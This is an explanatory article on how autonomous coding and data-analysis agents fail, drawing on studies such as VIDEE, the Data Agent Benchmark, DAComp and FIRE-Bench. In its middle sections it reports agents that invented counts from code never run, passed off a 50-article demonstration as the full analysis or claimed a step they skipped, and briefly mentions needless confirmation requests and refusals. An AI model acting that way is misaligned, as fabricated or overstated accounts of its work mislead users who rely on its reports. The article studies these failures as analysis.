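# How autonomous coding and data-analysis agents fail: oversimplified plans, invented results and fragile pipelines

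## What does an autonomous coding and analysis agent do?

An autonomous coding and analysis agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, writes and runs code to carry it out, and returns a finished product such as a report, a chart or a piece of software. It is built around a large language model, a system that has learned from vast quantities of text to generate text piece by piece. For example, a user might give the agent a folder of sales records and ask why revenue fell in the spring. The agent opens the files, chooses which comparisons to make, writes and runs the scripts, reads their output and writes an answer, often without further input from the user.

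An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing actions such as running code and reading the results. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *Understanding Agentic AI Systems for Data Analysis*, Wang and Liu point out that developers have used the word "agent" for anything from a single prompt to a team of cooperating models. They define an agent as a system that chooses its own next step, based on its goal, what has happened so far and the tools it can use. A chatbot answers and waits for the next question, whereas people tend to give an agent the whole job. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that when people wrote a blog post or article with Claude in the company's chat and office products, the median conversation ran to 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained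 one human prompt.

OpenAI's coding and work agents had about 20 million weekly users by August 2026, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that people still use Codex mostly for software work, but data work is a growing part of agent use. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions Anthropic studied for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share devoted to writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to about 20% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to the summary in *Seven Months In* (2026). Some companies run agents that only answer questions about company data. Uber's handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, according to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), and thousands of OpenAI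 employees use an in-house agent that covers 70,000 datasets.

### The loop

The basic cycle of these systems goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name is short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, which is a sentence or two about what to do next. It then issues an action, such as a search query or a command. It receives an observation in return, such as the search result, and uses it to write the next thought.

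Yao and colleagues also describe this formally. At step *t*, the model chooses an action based on its context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which is the record of every observation *o* and action *a* so far. Ordinary actions come from a set *A* of things the model can do to its surroundings. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language, and a thought is an action from *L*. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the context and so influences every later choice. The agent plans through these thoughts, using them to split the goal into parts, track which parts are done, and revise the plan when an observation differs from what it expected.

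To see what the loop added, Yao and colleagues compared it with the same model reasoning alone, without being able to look anything up, on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They read 200 attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning steps accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned alone and none of the failures under ReAct. However, reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for the model alone. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The model, Google's PaLM, is long obsolete, and so are the percentages, but the loop still makes each step depend on what the previous one returned.

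### The harness and the context window

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it needs other software to open files and run scripts. This software is called the harness, and it gives the model tools, files and a working loop. Claude Code and Codex are, strictly speaking, harnesses, and each can work with several models.

Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes the procedure in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and permissions, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back.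 This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call. The harness then shows that message to the user, and the run ends.

In this basic procedure, the run ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not its closing message is correct. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but also explains that the model determines how much of each a task needs. The results may therefore go unverified unless the user or the harness adds an outside check.

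The prompt cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has to hold the model's output as well as its input. Codex keeps no running memory on the model's side and resends the history with each call, so the conversation, file contents, command output and standing instructions all have to fit in the same window. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may exhaust it.

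Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter once it passes a certain length. In an early version of Codex, the user had to start compaction by hand, and the model wrote a summary to replace the conversation. Codex now does this automatically. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and the most important code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

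Suppose a user writes at the start of a data analysis that opinion columns should be left out. After two hours and one compaction, the model may no longer have that rule in its context, and its next script will then include the columns. Files on disk are safer, because an agent that has saved its intermediate tables can reopen them whatever has happened to the conversation.

### A run that goes well

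Imagine that a user gives an agent 2,000 news articles and asks: for each major person mentioned, how positive is the coverage? (A real experiment with news articles went much less smoothly than what follows.)

The agent begins by listing the files and reading a dozen of them. Then it settles on a plan, the list of analysis steps it intends to take. It may write the plan down, which Codex has a tool for, or the plan may only be implicit in what it does. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 such systems in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*. They distinguish agents that follow a set sequence of stages, which makes their work easier to reproduce, from agents that revise the plan as results come in. Revising the plan suits exploratory work, where a late discovery often sends the analyst back to an earlier step.

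The seven steps in this plan form a pipeline, a sequence in which each step uses the output of earlier ones.

| Step | What the agent's code does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Reads the files and counts them | A table with one row per article |
| Find names | Marks every mention of a person | A list of mentions, each with its article and sentence |
| Merge spellings | Groups the different forms of one person's name | The same list, with one identifier per person |
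| Select sentences | Keeps the sentences about each major person | Pairs of a person and a sentence |
| Score sentiment | Rates each pair from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable) | The same pairs, with scores |
| Aggregate | Averages the scores for each person | One row per person |
| Report | Sets out the results and the method | The finished document, for the user |

Several of these steps call for judgement. The request does not define "major", so the agent counts the articles in which each person appears, sets the threshold at 40 articles and makes a note to state this in the report. Merging the names also takes judgement, because "Anna Keller", "Ms Keller" and "the finance minister" may all refer to one woman, while "Keller" on the sports pages refers to a footballer, Jonas Keller. The agent uses the rest of the article to tell them apart. Company databases pose a similar problem. Ma and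 colleagues interviewed six enterprises that were building data agents and found that different systems often use different identifiers for the same item. A book might be bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another, and an agent has to notice the mismatch before it can join the tables.

Negative words can also distort the scores. "Keller condemned the brutal attack" is full of them but doesn't criticize Keller, so the agent rates the attitude towards the person and ignores the general mood of the sentence. It then reads 50 scored sentences itself to check whether the ratings make sense.

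The agent also has to choose how to average the scores. Suppose one article has ten sentences about a person, each scored +0.5, and another has a single sentence scored −0.5. The average over all eleven sentences is about +0.41, but averaging within each article first and then across articles gives 0. The first method gives long articles more weight. The agent chooses the second, which weights every article equally, because the user asked about coverage in general, and it explains this choice. The final report ranks the people, shows how many articles each score is based on, states the cut-off for "major" and describes the results of the 50-sentence check. Every number in the report comes from a file that the agent's code produced.

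### Crashes and silent errors

Errors occur even in a good run. For example, the loading script may look for a column called "text" that is called "body" in some files. Python halts and prints an error message with the line number. The harness adds the message to the prompt, and the model reasons about the missing column and writes a corrected script. The loop handles crashes well because a crash produces an observation that clearly requires a response.

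A silent error is a mistake that raises no error message and leaves a plausible output. Suppose the merging step had put both Kellers under one identifier. The minister appears in 100 articles with an average score of −0.3, and the footballer in 50 articles with an average of +0.6. The report would then list a single Keller with 150 articles and an average score of 0, which suggests neutral coverage, when coverage was negative for the minister and positive for the footballer. To find the mistake, the agent would have to check which names it had merged, but it would see no reason to do so because all the code ran and 0 is an ordinary score.

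A hasty repair can also turn a crash into a silent error. If the agent deals with the missing column by skipping every file that lacks it, the error message disappears, but the analysis may now be missing 300 articles.

### Where a run can go wrong

The same request can fail when the agent chooses the plan, carries it out, or reports the result.

Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, people make most of the decisions about what to do and the model makes most of the decisions about how to do it. When a user requests an analysis in one sentence, the agent also has to make some of the decisions about what to do, because the user has not said who counts as major or what counts as coverage. An agent could take a shortcut by scoring each article as a whole and assigning that score to everyone named in it. The code for this is short and would probably run the first time. But it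 measures the tone of the articles in which a person appears, so a widely admired doctor who comments on an epidemic would look like a villain. More careful programming would not fix this, because the program measures something other than what the user asked about.

The error with the two Kellers occurred while the agent was carrying out the plan. The plan was sound, but the code did something else. Similarly, the scoring tool might return values between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as neutral, while the averaging step assumes a scale from −1 to +1. Nearly everyone in the news would then appear to get favourable coverage. Such mistakes harm the later tasks that depend on the faulty one, as Wang and Liu observe of one such system.

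The model writes its final report by generating text from whatever is in the context window, and the basic loop does not compare that text with the files. The report could therefore describe a check of 50 sentences that never took place, or give an average that no script computed, even if every table on the disk is right. After a compaction, the model may also be working from a summary of its earlier steps instead of the steps themselves. A user who reads only the report would have trouble noticing any of this, but evidence of what the agent did usually exists. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's computer.

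## What went wrong when a coding agent analysed news articles on its own?

*VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that helps inexperienced analysts plan and run text analyses with AI agents. In a preliminary experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 2,000 news articles to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a model from early 2025), to see how an existing agent does this kind of work alone.

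Lee and colleagues ran ten sessions and scored each from 1 to 10. Four sessions each covered a single task, such as finding the names in the articles. The other six used two larger requests, one of them about media bias, which each called for a whole pipeline. The researchers ran each of these larger requests three times to see how much the results varied.

Finding names scored 8.25, while the media bias sessions scored between 3.1 and 6.3. Names are fairly easy to find because established software can do it, and anyone can check the list against the article. Media bias has no standard measure, so the agent has to decide what to count before it can write any code. Lee and colleagues add that text pipelines are also difficult because the data can change structure several times.

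The variation in the media bias scores matters as much as how high they were. The best session scored twice as high as the worst, even though the data, model and request were the same each time. Someone who ran the request only once would not know whether their score was near the top or the bottom of that range.

### Choosing the method

Lee and colleagues found that the agent settled on one method and presented it as definitive. This is a serious problem with a subject like bias. One analyst might measure how favourably a newspaper writes about each party's politicians, while another looks at which stories it leaves out. If the newspaper is neutral in tone but ignores every scandal on one side, the first analyst would find no bias and the second would find plenty. A reader with no training in text analysis probably won't realise that there was a choice of method if the report only gives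 a bias score. If the report also explains the agent's method and the alternatives, the reader can ask for a different one.

The agent, Claude Code, also replaced topic modelling with an easier method. It hardcoded the topics by writing a list of topic keywords directly into its script. Topic modelling techniques instead work out which subjects a collection covers from the texts themselves. BERTopic, a common tool for this, turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups documents with similar numbers, and picks out the words typical of each group.

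A script like this can only find topics that are already on its list. Suppose the list includes a health topic with the keywords "virus", "hospital" and "vaccine". An article about a computer virus would count as health news, and fifty articles about a polluted river might match nothing. The output would still be a neat table of topics and article counts, much like one based on a topic model. But the user wanted to know what the articles were about, and the table only counts how often they matched keywords the agent had guessed.

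When Lee and colleagues repeated a request, the agent built three different pipelines in three sessions. Some variation is normal, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and an early choice affects everything that follows. Two reasonable methods can also disagree, like the two ways of averaging sentiment scores described earlier. The variation becomes dangerous when the agent presents each method as definitive, because a user who sees only one answer has no sign that the others exist. Running the request again is an easy test. If the answers differ, the user at least learns that the result depends on the agent's choices.

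### Losing most of the articles

In another failure, the agent's code cut the text off at one million characters, leaving only about 500 to 700 of the 2,000 articles.

The round number may come from a default limit in spaCy, a popular software library for finding names in text, which refuses to process any single text longer than one million characters. The library needs roughly one gigabyte of temporary memory for every 100,000 characters, according to the error message shown in a user's support forum post, *Increase the maximum length of the ner training*. If the agent had joined all the articles into one long text, it would have hit the character limit, and cutting the text would have been the quickest way to get rid of the error. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern of a hasty repair that turns a crash into a silent error. It is better to process the articles one at a time, since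 a single news article is far below that limit.

Cutting the text at a fixed length biases the sample as well as shrinking it, because it keeps only what comes first in the file. If the file is in date order, the analysis covers only the earliest months, and if it is sorted by publisher, a comparison of newspapers leaves some out entirely. The remaining articles still produce believable names and totals, so to notice the problem, someone has to compare the number of articles that went in with the number the code processed.

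### Reporting work that never happened

In three of the six pipeline sessions, the agent wrote analysis scripts but never ran them, and it invented results that the scripts might have produced. One of these was "Anthony Fauci (156 mentions)", although no code had counted any mentions. The result is easy to believe because Fauci was the US government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases during the Covid-19 pandemic and could plausibly appear near the top of a list of people in the news. The precise figure also looks like the output of a count.

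The count of 156 mentions of Fauci is fabricated because no computation produced it, and it would be fabricated even if it happened to be correct. This is a different kind of failure from the lost articles. When code drops two-thirds of the data, the totals are wrong, but someone can repair the computation and run it again, which isn't possible with an invented total.

The agent also ran a demonstration on 50 of the 2,000 articles (2.5%) and presented it as the full analysis. Testing on a small sample before a long job is good practice, but the agent never ran the code on the rest.

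A sample of 50 is too small for most questions about individual people. Someone who appears in 40 of the 2,000 articles would count as a major figure in the imaginary analysis described earlier. In a random sample of 50, this person would appear in one article on average, and there would be about a 36% chance that they appeared in none. The report could therefore leave out a major figure, or base its conclusion about how the press treats someone on a single article.

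### The case for human oversight

Lee and colleagues conclude from the experiment that coding agents still need human oversight. They note that current agents follow the ReAct loop, which may be unreliable for complex work. They also warn that people who rely on an agent without understanding its procedure can get oversimplified analyses and draw false conclusions. They recommend breaking the work into stages and letting a person see and change the plan and the intermediate results, as VIDEE does.

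A person who read the plan before the agent started could object to a fixed list of keywords, and one who looked at the table after the first step could ask why it had 600 rows. The user is also often the only one who knows what they meant by "bias", so the agent can't settle that question by doing more checks.

The experiment tested only half of this argument, because the agent worked alone in all ten sessions. The results show that it was unreliable alone, but not how many of its errors a supervisor would have caught. Lee and colleagues also did not compare human supervision with simpler safeguards. A few lines of code could check that the number of articles in the results matches the number in the folder, which would expose both the cut-off text and the 50-article demonstration. Software could also check the saved session record and block any report based on a script that never ran. The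 case for a human supervisor is stronger for errors in the choice of method, because nothing in the files or logs looks wrong.

A person who checks a plan may also approve a bad one. In an example in the VIDEE paper, an imaginary analyst uses the system to study bias towards political figures in the news. The analyst picks the plan that seems most reasonable. The resulting pipeline labels each article as positive, neutral or negative, then combines these labels with the names in each article to look for bias towards each person. This is the same whole-article shortcut that made the admired doctor look like a villain. The analyst missed the flaw, even though Lee and colleagues chose this example to show the system working well.

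### How much ten sessions can show

The ten sessions show that these failures happen, but are too few to show how often. The agent attempted each single task only once. Three of the six pipeline sessions had unrun code. Even if those six were a random sample of such work, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 12% to 88%. All ten sessions used the same model, harness and collection of articles, and the model is now far behind the best available.

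Lee and colleagues scored the sessions by hand while promoting a rival system, VIDEE. Their scores deserve less weight because deciding whether a bias analysis merits a 4 or a 6 takes judgement, and a low score for Claude Code makes VIDEE look more useful. But most of the individual findings don't depend on the scores. Anyone with the session's files could check whether a script ran or how many articles it read.

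VIDEE has some of the same weaknesses, which makes it less likely that the problems in the experiment were peculiar to Claude Code. When Lee and colleagues let it plan without human help, its pipelines often failed to allow for texts too long for the model's context window. It also sometimes applied a step to the wrong thing, for example by labelling each document instead of each group of documents. Lee and colleagues report that these mistakes are difficult to detect.

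### A comparison with 104 other failures

A study of different agents by researchers with no rival product is a better test of these findings. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) tested three open-source systems: TaskWeaver, which writes code for each step of a plan in turn; MetaGPT, which imitates the departments of a software company; and AutoGen, in which several agents solve a task by talking to each other. They ran each system with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on the same 34 tasks, which involved collecting information from websites, analysing data and handling files.

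Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. Three of the researchers read the logs of the failed runs, grouped the failures by the stage at which they occurred, and agreed on a list of 19 causes. Some causes arose in planning. For example, the agent could break a task into unsuitable steps, plan something it could not do, or keep repeating a step that had already failed. Others arose in execution, such as faulty code, misused tools and missing files. The rest arose when the agent wrote its response. For example, it could lose part of the conversation because the context window was too small, return a sentence when the task required a number, or run out of attempts.

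In a case similar to the keyword list, the agent had to count the functions described on a web page. It assumed that the page used a particular formatting tag only for functions, so its code counted every element with that tag. Technical pages also use the tag for definitions and navigation, so the count was wrong. In both cases, the code ran without errors and returned an ordinary number, but it measured something other than what the user had asked about.

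In another case, a user asked an agent to check whether two datasets had a linear relationship, and the agent stopped to ask whether it should use a linear analysis, although the task description already said so. Claude Code made the opposite mistake with the news articles and treated an open question as settled. In a third case, the code requested a column whose name contained an extra space. The agent got an error message, tried to fetch the whole row instead, got an empty table, and kept failing until it ran out of attempts. That failure is a nuisance, but the user knows there is no answer, whereas the user in the news experiment received an answer and had no reason to doubt it.

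The table matches each of the six findings with the nearest cause that Lu and colleagues describe.

| Finding in the news experiment | Nearest cause in Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| One method presented as definitive | None |
| Keyword list in place of topic modelling | Code that conflicts with its original goal |
| Text cut off at one million characters | Code that runs but does not do what it should |
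| Invented counts from code that never ran | None |
| 50-article demonstration presented as the full analysis | None |
| Three different pipelines for one request | None |

So the two coding failures recur and the other four do not, probably largely because of how the study was designed. Lu and colleagues chose tasks that a computer could mark, and counted a run as successful only if its output exactly matched the known answer. An agent can hardly hide a choice between methods when the task has one right answer. They also ran each combination of task, system and model only once, so they could not have seen an agent build three different pipelines for the same request.

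It is less clear why the researchers reported no invented results. They read the logs, so they could have noticed a number that no code had produced. Perhaps this never happened, or perhaps they filed it under another cause, since an invented number and a miscalculated one both count as wrong answers. GPT-4o sometimes produced a valid plan and then failed to carry it out. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to needless requests for confirmation and partly to the model's safety rules against collecting data from websites. In the news experiment, Claude Code also left code unrun, but it went on to report results.

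Invented progress was nevertheless a known problem well before either study. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (2023), Huang, Vora and colleagues listed "hallucination about the current progress" among the main challenges for agents that run machine learning experiments. They made their own agent check at each step whether a result was confirmed or made up.

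## Why do agents commit to plans that are too simple?

An agent's plan can be too simple in several ways. It may answer an easier question than the one the user asked, as when Claude Code counted keywords it had guessed instead of finding out what the articles were about. It may address the right question but omit a step or data source that the answer depends on. The agent may also keep its first plan after the data has shown that it won't work, so a mistake it could have corrected becomes the final result.

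Tests larger than the ten Claude Code sessions give some idea of how often this happens, but their results differ on how much planning is to blame.

### The Data Agent Benchmark

After interviewing six companies about their data agents, Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets, which they spread across four database systems (PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB). One question asks which English-language books in the "Literature & Fiction" category have a perfect average rating. Each question has one correct answer, and a short program checks whether the agent's response contains it.

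The researchers started from public data, which is usually clean, and made it as messy as the data the companies had described. They deleted columns that would have made a question easy, then had a language model write the missing values into a passage of text. For example, the table of books has no column for the language or the publication date, so the agent has to find both in a paragraph of details. In a dataset of government contracts, one amount might be written as "1.5M" and another as "one million five hundred thousand dollars".

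In the main test, each agent tried each question five times, with a description of the databases and some hints about the messy data in them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in Codex, did best, answering correctly 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a ReAct loop, scored 52%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code, scored 48%. The best agent reached only 70% even when a question counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

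Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs on the book data and defined five types of failure. GPT-5 then sorted 196 wrong answers from all the datasets into these types. Runtime errors, such as a service that stops responding, were rare, and the researchers counted them separately.

| Type of failure | Example | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | The agent refuses without using any tool | 1% |
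| Wrong plan | The agent forgets that the books must have a perfect rating | 31% |
| Wrong data | The agent looks for a book's language in a column that doesn't contain it | 11% |
| Wrong implementation | The code mistakes part of a book's ISBN for its publication year | 57% |
| Runtime error | A request takes more than ten minutes | Counted separately |

Ma and colleagues put the combined share of wrong plans and wrong implementations at 90%, although their separate figures add up to 88%. Either way, the agents usually found the right tables and columns but then chose the wrong computation or carried it out incorrectly.

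The split between planning and implementation is less certain. When a newer model, GPT-5.4, sorted the same runs, it attributed 42% of the wrong answers to the plan and 44% to the implementation. A person who reviewed 30 of GPT-5's classifications agreed fully with 20 and disagreed with 7. Some failures, including the most striking one in the benchmark, are hard to classify because the choice of method and the details of the code are both at fault.

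### Fixed patterns in place of reading

When the agents needed a date or a name from a passage of prose, they nearly always wrote a regular expression. This is a fixed pattern that describes the shape of the text to look for, character by character, without regard to its meaning. A simple pattern for dates might be:

`\d{1,2}(st|nd|rd|th)? [A-Z][a-z]+ \d{4}`

From left to right, this pattern matches one or two digits, an optional ending such as "th", a space, a word that starts with a capital letter, another space, and four digits. Here is what it does with four sample records. The dates in the first two come from the benchmark's patent data, and the other two records are invented.

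| Text in the record | What the pattern finds |
|---|---|
| "dated 5th March 2019" | 5th March 2019 |
| "dated March the 18th, 2019" | Nothing, because the month comes first |
| "dated 18/03/2019" | Nothing, because the month is a number |
| "granted 5 March 2019, filed 12 June 2018" | Both dates, with no sign of which one is the filing date |

The agent could add a second pattern for "March the 18th, 2019", but its patterns would still miss "the eighteenth of March". According to Ma and colleagues, the dates in the patent data take many forms, and none of the agents' patterns covered them all. All three agents scored zero on the patent questions in the main test. In a later version without the descriptions and hints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7%, or one correct answer in fifteen attempts.

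A few missing dates can change the answer completely. One of the questions asks which areas of technology had their best year for patent filings in 2022, according to an exponential moving average. This average combines each year's count with the average so far:

*E*ₜ = 0.2 *x*ₜ + 0.8 *E*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is the number of filings in year *t* and *E*ₜ is the average for that year. Suppose an area's average was 100 in 2020, and the area had 100 filings in 2021 and 110 in 2022. The average stays at 100 in 2021 and rises to 102 in 2022, so 2022 is the best year. If the pattern misses a fifth of the dates in 2022 and none before, the count for 2022 falls to 88 and the average to 97.6, and the area wrongly drops out of the answer. Missing the same share of dates every year would lower all the averages by the same proportion and would not change the answer. But in an area with few filings, chance alone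 can make the losses uneven.

A search pattern can also match too much text. In the book data, one agent searched for any four digits starting with 19 or 20 and took the smallest number it found as the publication year. For a book published in 2004, this could return 1932, which was part of the ISBN. In a dataset of cancer patients, a search for "MALE" also matched the end of "FEMALE" and gave patients the wrong sex.

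Oddly, agents rely on patterns that can't read "March the 18th, 2019", even though the language models they are built on can read it easily. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a language model to extract information from the text, and only for one dataset of news articles. Cost is a likely reason, since a model has to process every word, whereas a pattern can search thousands of records almost instantly. The benchmark's most expensive dataset contains 95 megabytes of text about software vulnerabilities, and the agents pulled much of it into the context window. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this dataset's questions cost $269, out of $705 for the whole test, and it got only 8% of them right, so reading more text is not enough on its own.

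A compromise would be to use the pattern first, count the records where it found nothing, and have a model read only those. This would catch "March the 18th, 2019", but not the ISBN, because the pattern found something there. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made tools for extracting dates and names, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

### Answering an easier question

For another question in the benchmark, agents had to find the decade whose books have the highest average rating. One agent averaged each book's ratings and then averaged the results, but the correct method was to average all the individual ratings. The agent's method gives a book with ten ratings as much weight as one with a thousand, so it can pick the wrong decade.

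It's debatable whether this plan was wrong. In the earlier hypothetical analysis of news coverage, the agent had good reason to weight every article equally, and someone could just as reasonably want to weight every book equally. Ma and colleagues had other researchers attempt each question and reworded it until they considered it unambiguous, but they concede that some ambiguity may remain. In ordinary work, the agent could avoid the problem by stating which average it used.

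The substitution is clearer when a user asks for an explanation and gets a description. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 210 data tasks, 100 of them open-ended business questions with several acceptable methods. A language model graded the reports against detailed checklists written by experts. With the researchers' own harness, the best model, GPT-5, scored 51 out of 100. The agents did best on questions about what had happened, and much worse on questions about why it had happened or what the company should do.

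A table of sales by region and month looks like a reasonable response to "Why did sales fall?" and is far easier to produce than an explanation. An agent can switch to answering an easier question even at the last step. In one task, an agent had to write a profile of students at high risk of suicide. It selected the right students and calculated every average correctly, but then listed the averages again instead of writing the profile.

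### Leaving out a step or a source

In another task from DAComp, the agent had to select job listings by their education requirements. The data had a column for this, and the agent filtered on it correctly. But some listings gave the requirement only in the text of the job description, which the agent never searched. It therefore analysed 9,073 listings instead of 11,838, and Lei and colleagues gave it one point out of four for this part of the task.

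The missing 2,765 listings are 23% of the total, and employers who leave the column blank may differ from those who fill it in. Suppose the listings the agent found offer an average salary of $50,000, and those it missed offer an average of $40,000. The true average would be about $47,700, but the agent would report $50,000. A user would probably trust this figure because it is based on more than 9,000 listings.

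Agents can also leave out a step of the method. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions from 30 published studies of language models but withheld the studies' methods and conclusions, so the agents had to design and run their own experiments. It then split each agent's conclusions into single claims and compared them with the published findings. It scored the match with *F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the agent's claims that were correct and *R* is the share of the published findings that the agent rediscovered. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100 in runs mostly from August 2025.

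The agents did well when the question largely determined the experiment. Codex averaged 91.7 on a study of whether a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in a long text. The agent only has to move the passage and measure accuracy at each position.

The agents did badly when the experiment needed a control, a comparison case that differs in only one respect. One study asked whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model predicted higher medical costs for patients of some races. The original researchers first removed every indication of race from the patients' notes, then added one racial label at a time to otherwise identical text. According to Wang and colleagues, every agent skipped the first step. If a note already describes a patient as a Black woman and the agent adds the label "White", the model receives contradictory information, and its prediction shows little about the effect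 of either label. Two of the four agents scored zero on this task, and the best scored 34.2.

This example is less clear than it seems, because the same paper's appendix includes a report in which an agent says it removed all the racial cues. That agent found no significant difference between races, although it could use only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 responses. Either the agent reported a step it never carried out, or it removed the cues and the claim about "every agent" is too strong.

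### How often the plan is to blame

The answers differ greatly across the three benchmarks. The FIRE-Bench figures come from the project's website, where Wang and colleagues sort the errors by the stage at which they arose.

| Benchmark | Planning | Carrying out the plan | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark | 31% | 57% | Wrong data 11%, no attempt 1% |
| DAComp, open-ended questions | 20.65% | 59.05% | Interpretation 20.30% |
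| FIRE-Bench | 73.6% | 8.6% | Analysis and conclusions 17.8% |

Some of this difference is real, because designing an experiment takes more planning than querying a database, and FIRE-Bench deliberately withholds the method. But the papers also define errors differently, and two of FIRE-Bench's choices raise its figure for planning errors. It counts a method that differs from the original study's as a planning error, and the language model that first labelled the errors was instructed to look for a planning error before considering an analysis error.

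DAComp's checklists, by contrast, allow for an average of about 13 valid approaches per task, so an agent loses no points for choosing an unusual one. Accuracy accounts for 66% of the points, which probably makes calculation errors more prominent.

Wang and colleagues checked whether they were penalising agents for good ideas. They judged that only 4.5% to 10.9% of the claims that didn't match the published findings were plausible alternatives, depending on the agent. Most of the mismatched claims contradicted the findings or had nothing to do with the question. This answers part of the objection, but a claim that contradicts a published finding can still be an honest result of a different experiment.

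Wang and colleagues also argue that as models improve, the bottleneck moves from coding to planning and analysis. The Data Agent Benchmark, which used newer models, doesn't support this for database work. Implementation was still the largest cause of wrong answers, or level with planning by GPT-5.4's count. The benchmark's range of 31% to 42% is probably the best available estimate of how often the plan is at fault for the questions companies ask about their data.

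### Staying with the first plan

An agent has little reason to revisit a plan that produces no error message. Ma and colleagues altered the contract numbers in two tables of the government contracts data by swapping characters that look alike, such as 0 and O. They altered each table separately, so many of the numbers no longer matched. An agent that joins the tables on these numbers loses the unmatched contracts without seeing an error.

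When given a hint about the problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9 as they tried to work out which numbers belonged together. Without the hint, they averaged 39.4 and 22.7 and never discovered the problem.

But the extra work improved only GPT-5.5's score, which rose from 38% of these questions right without the hints to 50% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 40% to 34%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 42% to 40%. These two agents therefore had information that the obvious plan wouldn't work but still couldn't find a better one.

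Changing plans can also make things worse. One agent had already found the correct answer to a question about sales records when it considered a hint about damaged identifiers. The hint applied to other questions about the same data, but the agent concluded that its answer must be wrong and replaced it with an incorrect one. Without the hints, it answered the question correctly in two of five attempts.

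Repeated runs suggest that an agent's result depends a lot on how the attempt begins. On one FIRE-Bench task, Claude Code's three runs had a mean score of 66.7 and a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give. The agent could evidently solve the task, but in one run it went wrong and didn't recover. Similarly, GPT-5.5 improved from 57% to 70% on the Data Agent Benchmark by starting again with an empty context window rather than revising an attempt already under way.

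### Vague requests

One explanation for overly simple plans is that users leave out information and agents guess it instead of asking. In interviews by Ma and colleagues, one software company gave "Which deals are 'at risk'?" as a typical question for its agent. The company considered a deal at risk if it was due to close within 30 days and had less than a 50% chance of success, or if the customer had billing problems or was using the product less. An agent that doesn't know this definition might just list the deals with the lowest chance of success. That list would look sensible but could leave out customers with billing problems.

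To ask a good question, an agent must notice what information is missing, and models are uneven at this. *QuestBench*, a 2025 study that Wang and colleagues summarise as the basis for one of their tasks, gave models problems that lacked a necessary piece of information and had them choose the question that would supply it. The models did well on school mathematics but struggled with logic and planning problems. A model that could solve a problem when given all the information couldn't always tell what was missing when some was left out.

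*QuestBench* tested whether models could pick the right question when they had to ask one, but not whether they would choose to ask, which matters more for an agent that can carry on without asking. The older agents that Lu and colleagues studied sometimes stopped to ask about things the task had already specified, so a general instruction to ask more questions could cause needless interruptions.

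Agents also made many bad plans on the Data Agent Benchmark, where the questions are precise and the agents received hints and descriptions of the data, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Removing the hints, or both the hints and the descriptions, changed no agent's average score by more than five percentage points.

### An early guess

Another explanation is that an early guess steers the rest of the run because it stays in the model's context. If an agent writes "I will extract the dates with a regular expression" at the start, its later steps are likely to focus on improving the expression, and the agent may not try other ways to read the dates.

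The best evidence for this comes from simpler tasks. Wang and colleagues describe a study, listed as *Hallucination Snowballing*, in which researchers asked models about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models stuck to early mistakes and then made further false claims. When the researchers showed them those claims separately, the models identified most of them as false. So the models often had the knowledge to avoid the later errors, but didn't use it once the first mistake was in the context.

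That study looked at short answers from models that are now old. An agent has an advantage because it runs code and sees results that can contradict an early guess. But the results of a bad plan often look normal. The agent that found 9,073 job listings saw a large table with no errors, and nothing in it suggested that there should have been 11,838.

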